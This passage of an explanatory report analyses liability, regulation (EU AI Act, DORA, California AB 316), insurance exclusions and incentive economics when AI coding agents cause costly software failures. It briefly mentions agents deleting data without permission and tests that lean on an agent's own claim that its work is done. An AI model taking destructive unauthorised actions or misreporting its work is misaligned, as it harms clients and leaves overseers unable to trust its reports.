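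A company can also become the provider of a system it did not build if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An integrator that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate with the integrator unless it had clearly stated, as it could in its standard terms, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

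A company that only puts its own name on a high-risk system normally also becomes its provider, but in that case Article 25 lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract.

Article 25 applies to AI-written code only when the finished software is itself a high-risk AI system. A coding tool is not high-risk merely because it writes code, and an ordinary database does not become an AI system because a model wrote part of it. Even when the finished software is a high-risk AI system, the coding agent's vendor could argue that the Article covers parts of the system and not the tools programmers used to write it. The Article refers to tools "used or integrated" in the system, which could support either view.

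The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. This entitles a coding-tool vendor to the documentation, but not an integrator that only uses the finished tool.

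### Banks and their technology suppliers

Financial regulators held banks responsible for their suppliers long before coding agents existed. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, a technology company in the same Spanish banking group as TSB, built and ran the platform using 85 subcontractors.

The customers' data transferred successfully, but the platform failed immediately. Branches, telephone banking, the website and the mobile app all had serious problems, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that tests of the platform under heavy use had covered only one of its two data centres.

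TSB paid customers £32.7m in compensation. In December 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank £48.65m for failing to manage the migration and its risks properly, including the risks of outsourcing. In April 2023, the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the migration, £81,620. It found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised SABIS properly, and had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform.

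SABIS had given TSB a written assurance about its readiness, but much of it described what SABIS expected to achieve rather than what it had tested. Accepting it was like approving a merge based on a written promise that the tests would pass. Because SABIS and TSB belonged to the same group, TSB was better placed than most clients to ask for evidence.

Reed and colleagues point out that rules like these assume named people can foresee and control the risks of their work, which becomes harder when an AI agent chooses its own steps. Abarca's case did not raise that difficulty, because an executive can ask for a test report whether or not the technology is predictable. An executive would be harder to judge if the bank had tested an agent well and the agent then did something new. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible but take more account of suppliers that helped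 create the risk.

In the EU, DORA has imposed a similar rule through legislation since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28, financial firms that use technology suppliers "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations. The practical reason is that a bank's customers and supervisor can deal with the bank, but have no contract with its integrator and may not know which company hosts its backups. If outsourcing removed the duty, a bank could also weaken its own supervision by adding another supplier.

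DORA makes several of the safeguards in this chain compulsory. Article 9 requires a financial firm to record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems in a controlled way. Article 12 requires it to test periodically that it can restore its backups. The firm's board is ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. The bank can pay a supplier to do any of this work, but it must make sure the work gets done.

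Article 30 also requires certain contract terms. Every technology supplier must promise to help when an incident affects its service, either at no extra charge or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports an important function, the bank must also have rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. DORA does not give the bank a right to compensation, and the parties can still negotiate fees, liability caps and who pays for lost profit.

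European regulators can supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025, they named the first 19, including Amazon's cloud business, Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services. Some of the companies that control the technology are therefore under supervision, but this doesn't release the banks from their own duties. An integrator too small for the list answers only to its client, and the bank may not know about a coding tool the integrator uses during development.

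### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars any defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule can cover model providers, coding-tool vendors and integrators.

The law rules out only that argument. A defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. It can also rely on other defences, such as a valid limit on liability in its contract.

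An integrator cannot argue that it is not liable because the agent chose a command by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected an agent to choose such a command. In practice, the two arguments may be close. The second depends on evidence about what engineers knew, and published incidents weaken it, as Blycha and colleagues argue.

AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. A business that lost money still needs a claim under a contract, in negligence or on another legal basis, and the economic loss rule still blocks many negligence claims. The law also does not address a customer's agreement to accept the risk. If a customer turned on automatic execution under Anysphere's terms, the company could argue that the customer had agreed to bear the resulting loss. It would not need to argue that its agent acted autonomously, so the customer would have to attack the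 clause on grounds other than AB 316.

### What would change for the client

None of these laws alone would reduce the $7.6m the client bears under its contracts, but some would change its position in other ways, depending on what kind of business it runs and where.

DORA would make the largest difference if the client were an EU bank. The bank could not treat the staging test as optional, and it would have to make sure that somebody had tested the backups. Either test would have prevented nearly all of the loss. After the failure, the bank could get help from its suppliers and inspect their records, because DORA requires its contracts to include those rights.

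However, the bank could also face penalties from its supervisor, and its suppliers would cite the rules it had broken as evidence of its fault. If a judge raised the bank's share of the fault from 20% to 30%, the most it could recover in negligence, without any caps or exclusions, would fall from $8m to $7m.

The Product Liability Directive would expose a client that serves consumers to further claims. Suppose the client sold an online photo service in the EU under its own name, and the migration also corrupted 2,000 customers' private albums. If each album cost $100 to restore, the customers could claim $200,000 from the client, even if it had not been careless. A defence that the client used the photos professionally by storing them looks weak, because accepting it would remove much of the protection that the Directive gives users of online services.

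The client would then seek the money from its suppliers. If the contracts covered this loss and divided it as before, the integrator would owe $110,000 and the managed-services firm $50,000, and the client would cover the remaining $40,000. If the suppliers persuaded a court that the payments were a consequential loss excluded by the contracts, the client would bear the full $200,000. The client could reduce that risk by negotiating an indemnity for consumers' claims under the Directive.

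In a California court, AB 316 would stop the integrator from arguing that it isn't liable because the agent acted autonomously. That would add little to the client's case, since an engineer had approved the script. It would matter more if the agent had run the migration without approval, because the integrator would have fewer human decisions to explain and would be more tempted to blame the software.

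The Cyber Resilience Act might help the client get information if the integrator had supplied the software as its own product. The integrator would then have to report the failure and inform the client, as an affected user, if the failure had severely affected the product's ability to protect important data. The integrator could argue that the script was faulty maintenance rather than a security incident. Article 25 of the AI Act would not apply, because a customer database is not a high-risk AI system.

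## What insurers cover and exclude

In the worked case, the client's contracts leave it with $7.6m of its $10m loss. Insurance could pay most of that and also what the two suppliers owe. That depends on which policies each company holds and, increasingly since 2025, on whether AI wrote the code.

### Which policy pays for what

The integrator and the managed-services firm would claim on technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), a type of professional liability cover. It covers claims by customers that a mistake in the firm's work cost them money, and usually the firm's legal fees too. This is normally the most important policy for faulty software because the losses are mostly financial.

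The client needs cover for its own losses. Cyber insurance can pay to restore data and to replace profit lost while systems are down (business interruption). Some cyber policies pay only if an attack caused the outage. The worked case involved no attack, so the client's policy would have to also cover ordinary system failure. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that property insurance may also cover business interruption involving AI, but property insurers generally require physical damage first.

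General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property. It could pay if faulty code made a warehouse robot hit a worker. It would probably pay nothing in the worked case, because the standard American form does not treat electronic data as tangible property.

### Following the claim

Suppose the client loses $10m and its cyber policy covers everything above a $1m deductible. The client bears the first $1m and the insurer pays the remaining $9m. The insurer then takes over the client's rights against the suppliers (subrogation) and can sue them in the client's name.

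The insurer gets those rights subject to every limit the client agreed to. Both contracts exclude lost profit, so the insurer can recover only $2.4m and bears the other $6.6m. Each supplier passes the claim to its own E&O insurer after paying a deductible, assumed here to be $0.25m.

A contract can also waive the insurer's right to sue. Suppliers like these waivers because an insurer, unlike a client, has no working relationship to protect. A client that gives away its insurer's rights without permission can lose its cover, so it should first check that its policy allows a waiver.

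The table shows who bears the $10m, in millions of dollars. It gives the client's insurer the whole $2.4m, as English courts normally would. Some American courts would let the client recover its deductible first.

| Situation | Client | Client's insurer | Integrator | Integrator's insurer | Managed-services firm | That firm's insurer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every policy pays | 1.00 | 6.60 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
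| Client waived its insurer's right to sue | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrator's policy excludes AI | 1.00 | 6.60 | 1.65 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Client's policy excludes AI | 7.60 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The integrator's insurer might also refuse to pay $150,000 of the claim, which is the model provider's share of the fault. The integrator is liable for that share only because it accepted it by contract, and professional policies often exclude such liability. If the insurer did pay, it could seek reimbursement from the provider, but only up to the $40,000 that the integrator could have recovered.

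### The new AI exclusions

Until recently, few policies mentioned AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers covered AI losses because their policies didn't exclude them, an arrangement coverage lawyers call "silent AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses distrust their existing cover.

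Insurers have started to remove cover for losses involving AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. According to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

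CG 35 08, published as the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content, "including but not limited to text, images, audio, video or code". The exclusion therefore plainly applies to AI-written code. But general liability insurance would not have paid for most software failures anyway, so Verisk's forms matter mainly for software that controls physical equipment.

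An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is a bigger threat to an integrator because Berkley wrote it for E&O policies, among others. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Insurance Journal, it also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that others made with AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording from other insurers that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

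In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and trade reporting. They judged that one Berkley form excluded 39 of the threats. They found that Verisk's forms excluded only three, but warned that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

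The number of businesses these exclusions affect is less clear. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show that it has. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI.

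By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general liability and E&O policies. Competition may slow their spread. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt them quickly but told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive to buyers.

### What counts as a loss from AI

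As of July 2026, no leading court case had addressed these exclusions. American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link. But they tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, and the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. The answers in the table are therefore only likely outcomes.

| Event | Verisk's general liability forms | Exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of AI | Berkley's exclusion |
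|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's script damages records, and the client sues the integrator | Irrelevant, because the policy does not cover damaged data | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| The client sues the managed-services firm for not testing the backups | Irrelevant | Covered if the firm used no AI | Open to dispute |
| An engineer writes a faulty script after asking a chatbot how the database works | Irrelevant | Probably excluded | Open to dispute |
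| AI-written control software makes a machine injure a worker | Probably excluded | Usually irrelevant, because E&O policies rarely cover injury | Usually irrelevant |
| An engineer writes a faulty script without using AI | Irrelevant | Covered | Covered |

For suppliers, the most worrying case is the managed-services firm's position under Berkley's quoted wording, which is not limited to the policyholder's own use of AI. The firm could lose its cover if another company in the chain used a coding agent.

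The integrator could argue that the loss arose from its engineer's careless approval, not from AI. But to keep its insurance, it would have to stress the carelessness that the client is trying to prove.

A supplier that labels its AI-written code could also lose cover, because a commit that lists a model as co-author gives the insurer evidence for an exclusion. A competitor that leaves such code unlabelled may keep its cover. Hiding AI use from an insurer that asks about it is riskier still, because a false answer in an application can invalidate the policy.

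### Policies written for AI failures

There is a small market for the cover these exclusions remove. Leung and colleagues list a liability policy from Armilla, a specialist AI insurance firm, whose limit has been $25m since January 2026, and one from AIUC with a limit of $50m. The German reinsurer Munich Re sells cover that backs a company's guarantee to its customers that an AI system will perform as promised. With that backing, a coding-tool vendor could promise more than its standard terms do.

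Either liability limit would be large enough for the worked case. But Trout and colleagues describe the new policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and nobody has published enough claims data to show how readily these insurers pay. Leung and colleagues worked from what insurers advertise, not from signed policies. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, but drift caused none of the 3,054 AI incidents in a companion study they cite. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type of incident, so insurers do not seem to have designed their cover around the failures that happen most often.

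AIUC ties its policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires an AI system to reach set scores in quarterly tests. Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask about an agent's permissions, how often people override it, and its records of tests and incidents. They also want insurers to ask for evidence that the company can reverse a change. In the worked case, asking for this evidence might have revealed that nobody had tested the backups.

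These insurers prefer technical tests to annual questionnaires, which can miss risks the customer doesn't know about. PocketOS did not know that its token could delete storage, so it would have given an insurer the wrong answer in good faith. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to go further by monitoring all of a customer's agents, blocking harmful actions and insuring the remaining risk. Blocking the deletion would have helped PocketOS more than a payment months later.

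### Whether insurance improves care

Insurers lose money when their customers make mistakes, so they have a reason to demand better practice. Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard in business.

Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers consistently had loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) more than 20% below the market's. They also report a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among those with insurance, compared with 250% across the economy. Selection could explain both differences, because careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance and good insurers choose careful customers. That selection could still improve practice, but only if careless firms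 cannot buy cheap cover elsewhere.

The opposing argument is that a company takes less care once an insurer will pay. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are among the sceptics, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, concedes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. Trout also finds that insurers can do much less to improve safety for small risks and product accidents, because market pressure already gives firms a reason to be careful. A failed migration fits that description well, since the client can take its business elsewhere.

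Small suppliers are an exception. An integrator with $0.5m in assets can lose no more than that, whether it owes $1.65m or $16m, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to improve its work. An insurer could do more by refusing to cover it without a restore test or proper code review. If the insurer excludes the risk instead, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal", the integrator faces no new checks, and a claimant owed $1.65m is left $1.15m short.

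Insurance is therefore most likely to help where the insurer checks the specific safeguards that prevent a loss, both before and after selling the policy. Evidence from cyber insurance modestly supports this view, but AI policies are too new to have produced any evidence.

### When many customers depend on one model

Insurers rely on losses being largely independent. An insurer covering 1,000 integrators, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a $1.65m claim, can expect about one claim a year, and ten in the same year would be extraordinarily unlikely. If the whole risk instead came from a single model fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of affecting every integrator, the average annual cost would be the same, but the insurer would owe $1.65bn at once when the fault occurred.

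Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Policy Committee has identified this kind of concentration as a possible source of systemic risk.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model of financial agents to estimate how sharing a base model affects the capital needed to cover losses. A single agent needs $2,245 to cover its losses with 99% confidence. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because few fail together. If all 256 share a base model, each needs $782, about five times as much. The ratio depends on how strongly failures are linked in the mathematical model, and it may differ for coding agents.

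Using models from several providers may reduce risk less than it seems. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this happens outside finance.

No shared weakness in AI agents had caused a major insured loss by July 2026, and Trout and colleagues consider the current risk low or manageable, partly because most developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps during an outage but doesn't fix code that a model has already written. If one version of a model often made the same mistake in migration scripts, the mistake would remain in clients' software even after the provider fixed the model.

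For now, insurers limit this risk with low policy limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations (false outputs stated with confidence). This exclusion could make AI insurance much less useful to an integrator, since an insurer might call any faulty script a model failure. Trout and colleagues admit that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's bad configuration.

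Insurers also have to decide when related losses count as one claim. Suppose a coding agent puts the same fault into an integrator's work for five clients, and the integrator owes each of them $1.65m. The integrator's policy pays up to $3m per claim above the $0.25m deductible, and up to $10m a year. If the losses count as five claims, the insurer pays $7m and the integrator pays $1.25m. If they count as one, the insurer pays $3m and the integrator pays $5.25m.

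## Whether shared responsibility weakens the incentive to prevent failures

Four companies contributed to the $10m loss in the worked case, and any one of them could have prevented it. How much a company spends on prevention depends partly on how much it expects to pay after a failure. If each expects to pay only a small part of the loss, all four may spend too little, even when the precautions would cost far less than the loss.

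### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of failure multiplied by the harm. Economists express this as minimising x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of failure at that level of spending, and h is the harm.

Suppose regular restore tests would cost the managed-services firm $100,000 a year and cut the annual risk of a failure like the one in the worked case from 5% to 3%. Without the tests, the expected loss is 5% of $10m, or $500,000 a year. With them, it is $300,000, so spending $100,000 on tests reduces the expected loss by $200,000.

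The managed-services firm would owe $0.75m under its contract after such a failure, so cutting the risk by two percentage points saves it only $15,000. The table shows how much the firm would have to owe for the tests to save it as much as they cost.

| What the firm would owe after a failure | Amount | Its yearly saving from the tests | Worth $100,000 to the firm? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Its share under the contract, which excludes lost profit | $0.75m | $15,000 | No |
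| Its full liability cap | $1.2m | $24,000 | No |
| 25% of the whole loss | $2.5m | $50,000 | No |
| Half of the whole loss | $5m | $100,000 | Breaks even |
| Its own 25% and an insolvent integrator's 50% | $7.5m | $150,000 | Yes |
| The whole loss | $10m | $200,000 | Yes |

Sharing the loss by fault cuts the firm's saving from $200,000 to $50,000, and excluding lost profit cuts it further, to $15,000. The rest of the benefit goes to the integrator, which saves $33,000, and the client, which bears $7.6m of each failure and saves $152,000.

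The client would therefore gain by paying the firm $100,000 to run the tests. According to the Coase theorem, companies that can bargain at no cost will agree on the worthwhile precautions whoever is liable. But bargaining has costs. The client has to find out that nobody is testing the backups and then check that the firm does the tests. Insurance can also reduce the client's incentive to pay for tests, since a client that bears only a $1m deductible saves just $20,000.

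Bargaining is even harder over improvements to the AI model. Suppose the model provider could spend $5m a year on changes that cut the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points at each of 1,000 clients like this one. That would prevent an average of one $10m failure a year. If the provider's liability were capped at $40,000 per client, it would save only $40,000 a year. Even if it paid its full 5% share of every loss, it would save only $500,000.

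Each of the 1,000 clients would save $7,600 a year, or $7.6m in total, which is more than the $5m the improvement costs. But a client would get the better model even if it paid nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The provider could instead recover the $5m through higher prices, as long as customers can tell a safer model from an ordinary one.

### Why dividing the loss is not enough

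Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) considered a team whose members each choose how much effort to make when nobody can observe the effort, only the joint result. He showed that if the members' shares of that result always add up to the whole, no way of dividing it gives every member the right incentive, so the problem does not come from choosing the wrong percentages.

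The reasoning is short when each member's payment changes smoothly with the team's output. Border's lecture notes on the theorem, *Moral hazard in teams*, require the payments to add up to that output. For the team as a whole, a member should work harder as long as an extra dollar's worth of effort produces more than a dollar of output. The member will do so only if they receive the whole of each extra dollar. Since the members must divide that dollar among themselves, at least one member of any team of two or more will receive less than the whole and therefore do too little.

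Likewise, four companies cannot each bear a whole $10m loss if their payments must add up to $10m. They could do so only if the payments totalled more, for example if each paid $10m to an outsider and the chain lost $40m. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for having a principal, somebody outside the team who administers a scheme in which the shares don't add up to the total.

A regulator's fine has part of this effect, because the money leaves the delivery chain. TSB paid fines on top of compensation, so its failed migration cost it more than its customers received. Private companies would find such a scheme harder to arrange, because an outsider that collected $40m from every failure would have little reason to want fewer failures, and a small supplier could not risk a penalty of that size.

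Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's unbalanced contract does not always work when team members dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes everybody except one member after a bad result, may then work even though the payments balance. If the companies chose the survivor by lot, none could be confident of escaping. With four companies, a careful integrator seems very unlikely to accept a three-in-four chance of a heavy penalty for somebody else's mistake.

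Holmstrom's theorem applies when people can observe only the joint result, but a software chain leaves other evidence. The managed-services firm can show the client the output of a restore test, and the client can make part of the fee depend on it. That payment rewards the precaution itself, so the firm has a reason to take it even if it would bear only a small part of the loss from a failure. Careful code review leaves much less evidence to base a payment on, so it is closer to the situation the theorem describes.

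### How a negligence standard can help

Liability under negligence law also depends on what each company did. A company pays only for harm caused by its failure to meet the required standard of care, so it owes nothing for a failure that happens despite adequate care. If courts set the standard at the level where further care would cost more than it saved, meeting it becomes each company's cheapest choice.

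If the other three companies have all been careful and the managed-services firm skips its tests, it is the only company at fault and owes the full loss that the tests would have prevented. Skipping them would save $100,000 a year but add $200,000 in expected damages. The threat of owing the full loss is therefore enough to make the firm test, although no company that meets the standard pays anything. Negligence avoids Holmstrom's result because the client bears the losses that remain when all its suppliers have been careful.

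The answer changes if the firm expects the others to be careless. With 25% of the fault, it would owe an average of $50,000 a year for the failures its tests would have prevented, which is still less than testing would cost. If courts made a careless firm pay its share of every failure, including those its tests would have missed, the firm would expect to pay 5% of $2.5m, or $125,000, and would therefore test. The choice of causation rule can thus determine whether a firm that expects others to be careless is careless too.

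The article *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* also considers cases like the two faulty scripts, where neither supplier is liable under the but-for test. Unless courts make an exception, neither supplier has a reason to be careful.

Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that the law's traditional approach, joint and several liability, comes close to an efficient rule if the company that pays can recover contributions from the others. Golding, in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, examined what happens when courts lack the full information that this argument assumes. The assumption is particularly doubtful for AI-written code, since a court may not know what a reasonable review of an agent's work looks like or how often such a review would have caught the fault.

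Courts' errors in judging reasonable care can lead firms to take too little care or too much. An integrator that expects courts to excuse a quick look at the code will do no more than that. If it fears that a judge will treat any missed fault as negligence, it may require three reviewers for trivial changes. Settled professional standards would reduce both risks, but coding agents change so quickly that a standard could be out of date before a court applied it.

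Negligence law also does little to motivate firms too small to pay damages. A managed-services firm with $0.5m in assets would save at most $10,000 a year by running the tests. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied rules that keep out firms without enough money or insurance. Such rules can improve care, but they may exclude some small firms that would do useful work. Compulsory insurance tends to help when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and to weaken incentives when they cannot.

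Whether a solvent company should pay an insolvent company's share is harder to settle. The table shows that the managed-services firm would pay for restore tests if it expected to bear the integrator's share as well. But the integrator, knowing it could not pay, would still have little reason to review its code. *Joint Tortfeasors*, a survey chapter on these rules, concludes that neither joint and several liability nor liability for separate shares is always better for prevention, because the better rule depends on which defendants can pay.

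The effect of shared responsibility on prevention also depends on whether one company can supervise the others. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, an article about construction, says that economists generally favour joint and several liability where one company can monitor the others, as a main contractor can with its subcontractors. Proportionate liability may suit companies that work independently. By that reasoning, an integrator acting as lead supplier should answer for the managed-services firm it hired. An integrator with a separate contract has no right to inspect that firm's backups, so making it pay when they fail would do little to get them tested.

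### How a weak safety rule can make things worse

If liability does not give companies enough reason to be careful, a regulator could set a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that the effect of such a minimum depends on which companies it covers.

Their model has a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist that adapts its technology. The two agree how to split the revenue. The developer then sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can raise. Each pays for its own contribution, and its costs rise faster the more it does. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue is proportional to it. The companies know each other's costs, neither can fall below the minimum the regulator sets for it, and both earn nothing if either withdraws.

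In one of their sets of parameters, every cost and revenue coefficient is 1. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49, the developer contributes nothing, because it realises that the specialist will have to meet this minimum without its help. The specialist then does all the work and stops at 0.49.

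| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall in safety is small, but the specialist loses nearly all its profit. Less than a third of that loss goes to the developer, so the two companies together earn less than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, for any split of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some rule of this kind with a minimum below the level they would have reached voluntarily reduces safety.

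The last row of the table shows that regulating both companies gives a better result. Each would benefit if the other did more for safety, but neither trusts the other to keep a promise to do so, since it could save money by doing less when its turn came. Binding minimums prevent this, and in this example they double safety and give the two companies the highest possible combined profit. Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that setting both companies' minimums slightly above the levels they would choose voluntarily leaves both better off.

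A modest duty on integrators to check AI-written code could lead model providers to check it less themselves. The size of this risk depends on whether the integrator's work can replace the provider's. In the theoretical model, a unit of safety is the same whoever supplies it. In practice, an integrator can test a migration script but cannot retrain an AI model that tends to delete things without permission.

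Unlike the developer in the model, a provider that sells access for $100,000 a year does not receive half of what a client earns from reliable software, so it has less to gain from safety. It may already contribute little to safety, which would leave less for a weak rule to remove. Laufer and colleagues modelled minimum standards, not liability, so their theorem does not show that limiting liability to integrators would backfire, though providers could respond in a similar way.

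### Evidence from changes in American liability law

The theories differ on which rule produces more care, but changes in state law provide some evidence. Many American states have limited joint and several liability, often applying it only to defendants with at least half the fault. If concentrating liability on one solvent defendant were the best way to prevent harm, these reforms should have made accidents more common.

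Currie and MacLeod tested this in *First Do No Harm?* (2006), using a 10% random sample of American birth records from 1989 to 2001 in the states that had changed their laws. They compared births in the same county before and after a change, adjusting for national changes from year to year, a separate trend in each state, and differences between mothers such as age and education.

After states limited joint and several liability, childbirth complications that doctors can sometimes prevent fell by 13% and caesarean sections fell by about 7%. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised these complications by 6% and caesareans by about 5%. Neither kind of reform affected newborns' scores on a standard health check.

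Three features of the study make coincidence less likely. Complications that a doctor could not have prevented, such as a baby in the breech position, did not change. Most of the laws applied to injuries of every kind, so legislators were probably not responding to trends in childbirth. Courts in Illinois and Ohio also struck down packages of reforms after two years, so Currie and MacLeod could look for effects when laws ended as well as when they began.

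However, states often adopted several reforms at once. About 60% of the births under a cap on pain and suffering were also under a limit on joint and several liability. When Currie and MacLeod tested each reform separately, that limit's estimated effect on complications stayed much the same, but the estimates for the caps did not, so the 13% figure is more reliable.

They argue that the old rule weakened the link between a doctor's care and what the doctor might have to pay. A hospital could have to pay for a doctor's mistake, and a doctor for a nurse's. After the reforms, liability depended more on each person's own conduct.

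Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) looked beyond medicine and found fewer accidental deaths after states limited joint and several liability. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) had also compared state reforms with accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, but by Carvell and colleagues' account found no significant effect from changing this rule. Rubin and Shepherd point out that weaker liability can also reduce accidents by making medicines and safety equipment cheaper, which would make it harder to tell whether any fall in deaths came from greater care.

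These studies are evidence against assuming that dividing liability always reduces care. They are much weaker evidence about the size of any effect in software. Doctors and nurses treat the same patient in the same building, whereas an integrator may never meet the technician who runs its script. Injured patients had not usually agreed to limit what they could recover, but the client in the worked case had signed away $7m of its claim. If a contract already limits each supplier's liability to its own share, changing the general rule may have no effect.

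The results on damages caps are closer to the client's situation, since its suppliers also know in advance that they will not have to pay for part of the harm. The effect is in the same direction as in the calculation for the restore tests. But the caps are statutory limits on damages for pain, while the exclusion of lost profit was negotiated, and the client could have refused it or asked to be paid for accepting it.

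### When reviewers approve more than they can check

The calculations so far have treated each company as a single decision-maker. But inside the integrator, an engineer decides whether to approve a change, usually without knowing what the contract says about liability. That engineer may want to be careful but not have time.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision is made but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means enough time, attention and access to the code to work out what a change does and how it could fail. The paper argues that coding agents make this situation normal.

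Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which agents produce changes that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly check them. Suppose an engineer has six hours a day for reviews and needs 36 minutes for each, so H is 10 a day. The engineer can understand every change if G is also 10, but has only six minutes for each if G is 60. They argue that beyond some ratio of G to H, approval becomes a ritual in which the engineer relies on signals such as a green tick from the automated tests.

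More automated tests can make this worse, in their view. Seeing that a test passed is quicker than reading the code, so a hurried reviewer who sees more passing tests will read less code. Everyone can then follow the procedure without anyone understanding the change. After a failure, the reviewer cites the tests, which may have relied on the agent's own report that its work was finished.

Romanchuk and Bondar present no data. Their code examples are schematic, and they do not try to measure the ratio at which review stops working. They say their argument requires only that such a point exists, but a company cannot tell whether it has reached that point without a measurement. Their claim that review collapses suddenly rather than declining gradually also needs evidence.

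Tests that address the danger directly are more useful than the argument implies. In the worked case, running the migration once on a copy of the database would have exposed the damaged records, even if no engineer understood the faulty line. The test's value would have depended on who chose it and whether it resembled the live system. An agent's statement that its tests passed deserves much less trust than an independent run.

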